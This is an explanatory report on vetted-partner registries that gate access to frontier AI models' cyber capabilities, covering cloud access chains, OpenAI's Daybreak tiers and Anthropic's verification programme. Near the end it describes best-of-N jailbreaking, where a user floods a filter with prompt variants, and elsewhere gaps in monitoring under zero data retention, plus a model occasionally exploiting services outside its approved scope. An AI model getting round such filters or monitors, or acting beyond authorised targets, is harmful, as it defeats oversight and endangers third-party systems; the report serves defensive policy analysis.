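# Vetted-partner registries for access to frontier AI models

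## How outside companies reach a frontier model, and what a registry adds

A vetted-partner registry is a list of outside organisations that may use a restricted AI model because they have passed checks, accepted binding terms and agreed to continuing oversight. An organisation that breaks the terms can lose its place on the list and its access to the model. The restricted models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some developers now withhold certain abilities of these models, notably in computer security, from ordinary accounts, and need a way to decide who gets them.

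Most of the organisations concerned never hold the model itself. They are downstream parties, which use or build on a model that another company developed. They usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets their software call the model while it stays on someone else's servers. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, classes this as "restricted API and hosted access" and gives as its advantage that the provider can limit access and monitor use. Neither is possible after open release. The coalition notes that once a model's weights (its learned parameters) are public, the original developer can in effect no longer shut down what others build with them. A registry can therefore control access only to hosted models, and how well it does so depends a good deal on who hosts them.

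### The path of one request

A company might sell lawyers contract-review software that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model family. The company buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses to sell other developers' models. When a lawyer pastes in a lease and asks which clauses are unusual, the chain of access has four parties: Anthropic, AWS, the software company (the API customer) and the lawyer (the end user).

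Under Bedrock's standard arrangement, Anthropic delivers the model to AWS, which copies the software that runs it into a "Model Deployment Account". Each model developer has one such account per region, operated by Amazon's staff. Developers cannot enter these accounts, so they have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's replies, AWS said in April 2026. AWS also bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic learns about the software company only from AWS or from the company itself.

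AWS is closer to the customer: it has the customer's account and payment details, processes every request on its machines, and can suspend the account. It relies mostly on software to review traffic, and in April 2026 it described its abuse detection as fully automated. AWS may run classifiers on inputs and outputs, including those of models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) on Bedrock. These classifiers are algorithms that assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to a piece of text. AWS may then share the classifier metrics with the developer, which could learn that some fraction of its traffic looks like an attempt to write malware without being able to read any of that traffic.

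AWS also knows more about accounts than about the people using them. It explains that once somebody with the right permissions has enabled a model for an account, all users in that account can call it. So whoever admits the software company admits every employee and program working under its account. The lawyer is not one of these users, because her login is with the software company. Only the software company knows her name. It also sees her text and can close her account. AWS suggests, but does not require, that companies building applications keep watching for changes in how people use them.

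Since June 2026, Bedrock customers who want to use either of Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have had to opt in to a mode that sends their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Data from earlier Claude models stayed inside AWS.

Retention rules also differ between developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, written for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing.

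So Anthropic may now be able to read the lease, but it still does not know which lawyer pasted it in unless the text happens to include the lawyer's name.

Each party in the chain can cut off those below it, and a cutoff higher up affects more people. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software firm Avantra, gives an example in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). He recalls that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. This is one outsider's account, but it is consistent with the chain, because a developer mostly cannot identify the employees and end users whose nationality it would need to check.

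A direct sale involves fewer companies. If the software company buys from Anthropic, Anthropic holds the account, handles the traffic and can cancel the company's access by itself, but it still can't see the lawyer.

### How much access the cloud companies sell

Cloud partnerships brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The partners are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times reported the figures from the IPO prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October.

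The figure covers one developer, and revenue is a rough stand-in for access. It probably understates the cloud companies' share of API use. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, including about $2.16 billion through the cloud marketplaces. Subscriptions made up $789 million of the total, and about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by use. If all the cloud sales were pay-by-use, they accounted for about 57% of pay-by-use revenue.

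Other developers are also starting to offer their models through more than one cloud provider. OpenAI's models were already on Bedrock when the company began selling its frontier models through Google Cloud on 21 October 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud*, 2026).

For a registry this means that a developer acting alone can vet perhaps half of its customers at its own counter. For the rest it needs the cloud company to collect the identity documents, or to refuse service to anyone not on the list. The cloud company has its own interest in the answer. Reuters estimated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar they sold for Anthropic in 2025, so each applicant they turn away costs them income. (It costs Anthropic more, of course.)

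### The four parts of a registry

A vetted-partner registry starts with an admission check, done before the applicant gets access to the model. The check covers who the applicant is, who owns it, what it wants the model for and how well it protects its own systems. Banks call the identity part of this check know-your-customer, or KYC.

Binding terms come next. These are the promises the partner makes in exchange for access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users security capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts, has such terms. Binding terms can include flow-down terms, which the partner must impose on its own customers or contractors. In the example above, a flow-down term is the only kind that could apply to the lawyer, because her only contract is with the software company.

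An ongoing check tests whether the partner keeps its commitments. It can be usage monitoring, a renewed attestation (a signed statement that the terms still hold), an audit or a channel for complaints. The last part is revocation, which means withdrawing the partner's access or removing it from the list. A list with only the first two parts has no way to check on partners after they join or to remove those that break the terms.

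A usage policy is a much lighter control, because every customer accepts it and nobody reviews the customer first. Cloud customers must follow the model developer's policy, and AWS warns public-sector buyers to read it before they build anything, because it may restrict surveillance, facial recognition or predictive policing. Some of those restrictions are absolute, but the developer can lift others through an approval process. The policy then starts to work like a registry, because the developer decides whether to approve one named customer for one stated purpose.

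Acting without a required government licence is unlawful even if the seller is willing, whereas a place on a developer's registry is a matter of contract. Registries appeal mainly because developers can set them up without waiting for a legislature, but a refusal applies only to that developer's registry. The refused company can legally try another developer or download an open-weight model.

The word "registry" also has an older use in AI policy, for lists of models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments keep a database of frontier models. Developers would enter each model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would record:

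- the developing organisation, and whether the model is open-source
- its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it
- a high-level description of its architecture and of the hardware behind it
- its security standards, its evaluation results and the monitoring in place after release

The proposal deliberately leaves out licensing and mandatory standards, on the grounds that reporting existing information places little burden on developers. It would enforce registration through fines set as a percentage of turnover and a rule that third parties must verify a model is registered before using it. In a vetted-partner registry, the supplier verifies the user instead. A government with a perfect registry of models would know which models exist and what they can do, but not who was using them.

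The same work describes the US Federal Select Agent Program, which is much closer to a registry of users. The program keeps a national database of the organisations that handle a specific list of regulated substances. Each organisation must disclose which agents it will handle, who has access to them and what security measures it takes. Inspectors check these disclosures, and key individuals undergo background checks.

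### Who gets in: an illustrative calculation

No admission check is perfect, and when few applicants are malicious, even small error rates mostly affect legitimate ones. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 50 of them malicious, and screening rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. The registry then rejects 45 malicious applicants and admits 5. It also rejects 199 of the 9,950 honest applicants, so about 82% of the 244 rejected applicants are honest.

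The screening still reduces the share of malicious organisations, from 1 in 200 applicants to roughly 1 in 1,950 admitted partners. But a refusal is poor evidence against a company, since fewer than one in five of those refused meant harm. A developer that published its refusals, or passed them to other developers as a blacklist, would mostly damage honest firms.

An appeal process would admit more honest companies, but also more malicious ones. Suppose a second review clears 90% of the honest companies that appeal and wrongly clears 10% of the malicious ones. It would admit another 179 honest applicants and four or five more malicious ones, nearly doubling the number of malicious companies in the registry. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm one bad partner can do, which this calculation doesn't measure.

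The example also assumes that everybody applies only once. If a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of passing and can reapply under a new identity with the same odds each time, they have a better than even chance of being admitted within seven attempts.

### Keeping a promise after admission

A company that is honest when it applies can start cheating after it becomes a partner, when money is short or a tempting customer comes along. Whether it does depends on whether it would gain from cheating.

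Call the gain from cheating G, the loss to a partner that the registry catches L, and the chance of detection p. On average, cheating is worth G − pL, against zero extra for keeping the promise. The promise therefore holds when

p × L > G, or equivalently p > G / L.

If a company gains 2 units by cheating and loses 3 units when caught, the chance of detection has to exceed two in three to deter it. This assumes that the company keeps the gain even when caught and cares only about the average result.

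Two in three is hard to reach for anyone monitoring through a cloud company. A developer that receives only classifier metrics can hardly catch a particular partner on its own, so it has to rely on AWS. A developer that receives 30 days of text has a much better chance, but a partner that secretly resells its access may still generate traffic that looks ordinary.

A larger loss can make up for weak detection. If L is 10 instead of 3, a detection rate above one in five is enough. The loss may well be that large for an established business. ITPro cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, which found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Executives may overstate this, and a company that loses one vendor can usually move to another eventually. But a firm with paying customers and a product built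 on one model could still lose a lot from a ban.

However, the developer has to be willing to impose the ban, and big partners are expensive to lose. Anthropic's two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro, though no single customer has exceeded 10% in 2026. If a developer acts on only 80% of the violations it detects, the required detection rate in the example rises from 67% to 83%.

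The condition cannot hold when L is smaller than G, because p cannot exceed one. This happens when a banned partner can return under another name, since it loses only what it spends on a new identity and a few days of access. If that loss is 0.5 and the gain is 2, the detection rate would have to be 400%, so better monitoring cannot deter the partner. The loss has to be tied to something the partner cannot escape by changing its name, such as a deposit, legal liability or an owner whom the registry has identified and will recognise the next time.

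## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for computer security. The company could not tell from the wording of a request whether the user meant harm. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix the code or attack it, and may not own it. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards against such requests had hindered honest security work.

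OpenAI began to consider the requester as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. Members still had to follow the ordinary usage policy, and automated classifiers continued to monitor for suspicious activity.

### From pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI gave no membership figure in February. On 14 April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to reverse-engineer binaries (work out what compiled programs do without their source code). Two days later, OpenAI introduced the first participating organisations in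 *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack on the live target and tested it on a local copy. The published prompt did not establish that the user had permission to attack that website. At the highest access level, OpenAI relies on the customer's promise to attack only authorised targets.

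OpenAI described that preview as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable. Later models in the series are also more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August, to find unknown flaws and chain exploits, though the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on some of the company's tests. GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its framework for grading dangerous capabilities, one level above its predecessor. An attacker admitted by mistake in May would have gained a more permissive version of a public model, but since November they could also gain a more capable one.

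By then OpenAI had grouped the programme with its security models, its partner companies and a code-scanning product under a new name, Daybreak. On 10 August it split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Days earlier, it had delayed its next flagship model, Astra, because of hacking abilities that appeared in safety testing (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

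In November, OpenAI said Daybreak had "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI had also used that word in April for the number of individuals, so the public figures don't show how much the programme has grown.

NATO, one of the members, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. No team of reviewers could read that much, so monitoring has to be mostly automatic.

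### What each tier unlocks

Classifiers around an OpenAI model can block a security request, or the model itself can decline because of how OpenAI trained it. Daybreak Blue mainly relaxes the classifiers. Daybreak Red also gives access to models that OpenAI trained to decline less often.

In late November 2026, according to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, the tiers worked as follows:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
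|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for organisations that also hold Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
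| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access only with separate approval |

Anyone whose account includes GPT-6 Astra can use it, but its less restricted cyber capabilities are reserved for those with Red approval. As an exception, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra if their employer also has Red approval.

The two tiers differ greatly on advanced work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal OpenAI test made up of requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and similar material. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The test deliberately covers the hardest cases, so it is weak evidence about code review or incident response, where Blue should help more. But a defender who needs a working exploit gains almost nothing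 from Blue. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers have complained that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

One of OpenAI's examples from August is a request for a macOS tool that bypasses prompts from Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome cookies. Of the four configurations OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Browser cookies can keep a person logged in, so a thief could use the same code to take over accounts. The programme's terms forbid credential theft, but because the model will write the tool, OpenAI relies on those terms and its monitoring to prevent misuse.

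Daybreak is off by default, even after a customer is approved, until an administrator enables it for particular users or a named API project. This is tighter than Bedrock's usual account-wide access only if the administrator is careful, because the customer manages those settings itself.

### How individuals get in

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI's instructions put account security before identity:

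1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. They register at least two other ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key.
2. They save their recovery keys and sign in again, because enrolment logs them out of every device.
3. They complete an identity check.
4. They choose the physical key they will use for Daybreak and wait for the result, which can still be a refusal.

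The security key must hold a login credential that nobody can copy off the device. When the applicant registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify.

OpenAI tightened these rules in stages. From 1 June, it required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to enable Advanced Account Security. In August, it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, although it later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help pages.

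A physical key makes it much harder to take over a member's account by phishing or with a stolen password, but it doesn't prevent a member from signing in and running requests for somebody else.

The rule also gives OpenAI an ongoing check that needs no reviewer. Members who remove their last qualifying key or turn off the security mode can lose approval. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, they then have to repair the setup, verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of regaining approval. But the check covers only account security, so a member can pass it while misusing the model.

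OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, citing its identity-verification and eligibility requirements. The troubleshooting page does not list the excluded regions. Members everywhere must promise not to help sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors.

### How enterprises get in

An enterprise applies through a form that asks about the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use. In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants to expect a government ID check and a request for basic business information. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact to complete a Know Your Business check, the corporate counterpart of KYC. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability" checks and decides which tier, users and projects to approve.

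Organisations with Red access must make their employees log in through single sign-on, a login system the employer controls. By default, API customers can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so someone who steals an API key would also need access to the customer's network.

These checks also apply to customers who buy through a cloud company. Daybreak is available on Amazon Bedrock, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. This solves the admission problem that cloud sales create for this product, because AWS can sell access without deciding who gets it. OpenAI may still see less of what these customers do, and in April it warned that access through outside platforms might come with limits because it could have less visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose of a request.

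An identity check can establish that a company exists and that its contact is a real person. The planned use is harder to verify because it is mostly the applicant's own account. OpenAI may ask for more information before and after approval. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about usefulness more than risk. That fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aim in April of having "clear, objective criteria" and its promise to avoid arbitrary decisions about access.

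### The participant addendum

Enterprises accept a contract called the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum when they apply. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of the application form, includes the contract's August 2026 text in English. OpenAI has since reissued the form as *Request Daybreak Access*, and the contract may also have changed.

Under the first clause, the customer guarantees that its answers on the form are "true and correct in all respects" and agrees to report any material change. A false answer, or a failure to report a change in writing, is a material breach of both the addendum and the main contract. The employee who signs promises only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable care. An honest mistake can therefore put the company in breach even if the employee did nothing wrong.

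The next clauses allow the customer to use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and only through its own personnel. Prohibited conduct includes unauthorised access, credential theft, data theft, malware and denial-of-service attacks. Malware analysis, education and authorised testing remain allowed if they do not enable real-world harm or target live systems without permission. Whether a test is allowed therefore depends partly on who authorised it, but the addendum does not require the customer to send OpenAI proof of authorisation before the test begins.

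The fourth clause covers the customer's credentials, which are the organisation's ID, its API keys and the user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer is responsible for all activity under these credentials, may not share them with outsiders, and needs OpenAI's written consent before sharing or selling the capabilities they give access to. OpenAI's ordinary business terms already prohibit sharing credentials or reselling accounts, but they let a business customer build an application and serve its own end users through it. The addendum removes that permission, so the contract-review company from the previous section could use trusted access to test its own software but could not offer that access to the lawyer.

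Customers must also notify OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use, including use by their own staff for an unapproved purpose. Companies can have an incentive to stay silent, because reporting a rogue employee gives OpenAI evidence of the company's own breach and the addendum offers no leniency in return. Failing to report is also a breach, but OpenAI may never discover it.

Under the fifth clause, OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion". It may suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or impose new conditions. OpenAI does not have to prove misuse first, which is useful when an attack may be under way.

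The last clause makes the customer pay when a third party brings a claim over use that violated the addendum. The main contract's limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this.

Unlimited liability raises L in the earlier condition, p × L > G, where L is the loss to a partner that OpenAI catches. It matters most to a company with assets to lose. A shell company could sign the same clause and have nothing to pay with, which makes the business check at admission important. The indemnity also applies only if a victim links the attack to OpenAI's model and makes a claim, and many victims of hacking never learn what tools the attacker used.

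### The government version and the partner exception

Government customers can apply for a separate version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Its August terms restrict use to defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. General corporate security does not qualify. Contractors may use the access only within that scope.

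The government terms also prohibit resale, proxying (passing someone else's requests through one's own account) and embedding (building the model into a product). Without these prohibitions, a contractor could obey a ban on sharing passwords and still give outsiders the full benefit of the model. By late November OpenAI listed the same prohibitions for Daybreak as a whole, so the remaining difference is mainly the narrower purpose.

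OpenAI makes an exception for selected security companies. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 members of OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, including Accenture, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Approved partners may use the models in their products and services, but their customers do not get direct access to the models.

That makes the partner a gatekeeper. It knows the customer and can check whether the customer owns the systems it wants tested. OpenAI says safeguards can include identity verification, defined testing scopes and logging "depending on the work". The announcement mentions no specific contract term that every partner must impose on its customers, so outsiders cannot tell how strict this second check is.

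### Where enforcement is weak

The August addendum gives OpenAI no right to inspect a customer's systems or records. Instead, OpenAI can demand further documents and cut off a customer that refuses. This can catch a careless customer, but a dishonest one can choose which documents to send. The addendum also sets no date for repeating the original checks.

Applicants cannot appeal a verification decision. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, Support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some applicants can try again if the system offers another attempt. Withholding explanations makes it harder for people to learn how to beat the checks, but an honest applicant may never find out what went wrong.

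OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologised. Account holders had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected. It could evidently revoke access quickly and easily, and users bore much of the burden of its error.

Neither the addendum nor the help pages include a public list of members. OpenAI has named its 16 partners and some public bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the French agency ANSSI, but a company that hires a security tester has no register to check if the tester claims Red approval. A full list would help such clients and make complaints easier, but attackers could also use it to find accounts worth stealing.

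### Customers that keep no logs with OpenAI

Some API customers have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI deletes their prompts and the model's replies once it has processed a request, so its staff cannot review them later. Security teams have good reason to want this because they handle many secrets. A list of unpatched flaws in a bank's network, for example, is valuable to an attacker wherever it is stored.

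Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect. A user might ask for a script that lists the machines on a network, then a test for a known flaw, then a way to copy files from one of the machines. Each request could come from a legitimate tester, and only the sequence suggests an attack. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged every interaction separately. OpenAI also has no conversation to review if a victim complains weeks later.

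OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across interactions while keeping the no-retention promise. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August without making the technical details public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The company planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September.

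By November OpenAI generally required the system for API projects that combined GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention, which customers must obtain separately from Daybreak approval. The stricter rule therefore applies where a mistake could do the most harm. The system is an improvement on judging requests one at a time, but its value depends on how many attacks it catches, which can't be determined from a customer's promise to use it.

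Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic chose to keep the data for 30 days and called this rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the decision and saw a risk to its business if competitors did not follow. A security firm that refuses to let a developer store its findings can switch to OpenAI, so competition limits how much monitoring either company can demand.

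### What OpenAI has published about misuse

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many members it has suspended or how often members have misused their access. The completion rates above measure only how often the models refuse requests.

ETV Bharat reported that, in tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That should reduce accidents when an honest member defines the scope correctly, but it offers much less protection against a dishonest member who lists somebody else's server as an approved target.

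OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious cyber actors and by groups trying to distil its models (train their own on the outputs), according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The article gives no count and does not separate vetted members from ordinary users. A low number of suspensions among vetted members would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that members behave well or that OpenAI misses most violations. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need to test its monitoring, for example by having a trusted team stage attacks from approved accounts and publishing the share it caught.

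## Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. The company did not plan to release the model generally. It began by inviting partners to use it through a new scheme, Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which the announcement does not name, also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

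On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project. Many of the organisations work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic gave neither a cut-off nor a method for the estimate. New members had to meet security requirements before they got access, but the announcement does not list the requirements.

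The number of people at risk measures how much good access could do, but not whether an organisation can prevent unauthorised use of the model. If anything, the criterion favours large organisations, which have many employees and contractors who could leak access. The unpublished security requirements had to compensate for that risk.

An invitation list does have one clear advantage, which is that attackers can't apply. A developer that picks well-known companies itself should meet very few malicious ones. (Open-source maintainers were an exception, since they could request access through a separate programme.)

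But the developer also misses most of the people who could use the model well. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing included about 200. Some launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so an invitation could give them an advantage over competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry.

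### Opening the list to applicants

Security professionals without an invitation could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which started in the spring. It was free and reduced the blocks on legitimate security work, but at first it covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, not Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer Mythos-class model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. A US export-control directive soon temporarily suspended access to both. Mythos 5.1 followed on 31 August and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, each with a Fable counterpart.

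In August Anthropic also let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 without vetting them, by running the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Customers receive the findings but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That is plausible, because a user cannot ask for a working attack. But a list of unpatched flaws would still help a thief who had stolen the code.

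On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants. The merged programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
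| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and needed no new approval for the models they already used. Organisations that Anthropic had invited for defensive work therefore ended up with the fewest restrictions, after checks that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic tells critical infrastructure operators that most of them do not need Specialized Access.

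Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at three levels of access on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for ordinary users. With Defense Access, the middle tier, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they interrupted none, and the model succeeded in 34.

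That is a success rate of 68%, compared with 67.6% without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic still blocks some extreme actions in this tier in real time, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, it relies on vetting users and monitoring what they do.

### What applicants must prove

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or their business, describe their work and accept the terms. Organisations that want Red Team Access must provide more evidence. An established testing firm can submit an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a recent example of its work and a business registration at least one year old. Meeting the requirements for either kind of access does not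 guarantee approval.

A CVE credit is better evidence of skill than of honesty, and models like Mythos make it easier to earn. The age rule is more useful against a banned firm that wants to return under a new name, because a newly registered company fails it. The firm could still buy an older company, but that costs more than registering a new one.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives some reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including the legal environment where it works and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

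Members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. A security firm that serves clients without this approval can lose its place in the project. In an approved managed service, the member's staff run the model and review the results, and the customer never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly.

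### Which checks and terms are public

Anthropic's software can enforce some of the public rules, but for others Anthropic mostly has to trust participants' promises. Claude Console, its control panel for API customers, counts the approved users in the upper two tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra people. The Console also checks whether Defense Access members use API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, members may not use even these short-lived keys and will need credentials that are harder for a thief to copy.

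Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network connections. The programme's main help page does not describe any inspection to confirm these claims.

The help page also omits the full contract. Applicants can read and download the terms in an online portal, and firms that serve customers also accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. They must also confirm six security commitments, which the help page does not specify. Mondoo, a security company in the programme, says Anthropic's conditions cover security, confidentiality and responsible use, but a participant's summary does not establish what the clauses require.

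It is unclear whether Anthropic may audit members, because the help page lists no such right and claims on vendors' blogs are no substitute for the contract. Anthropic publicly reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It does not appear to have published how often it has done so or how many applicants it has refused.

### Thirty days of records

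The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, even companies with zero-retention agreements had to accept the rule to use the models.

The records can reveal what Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* calls best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But 300 nearly identical prompts are easy to spot in a log. Anthropic also hopes to use the records to detect espionage and data extortion campaigns.

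Automated systems do most of the searching. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, the software flags possible harm, and a log they cannot change records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

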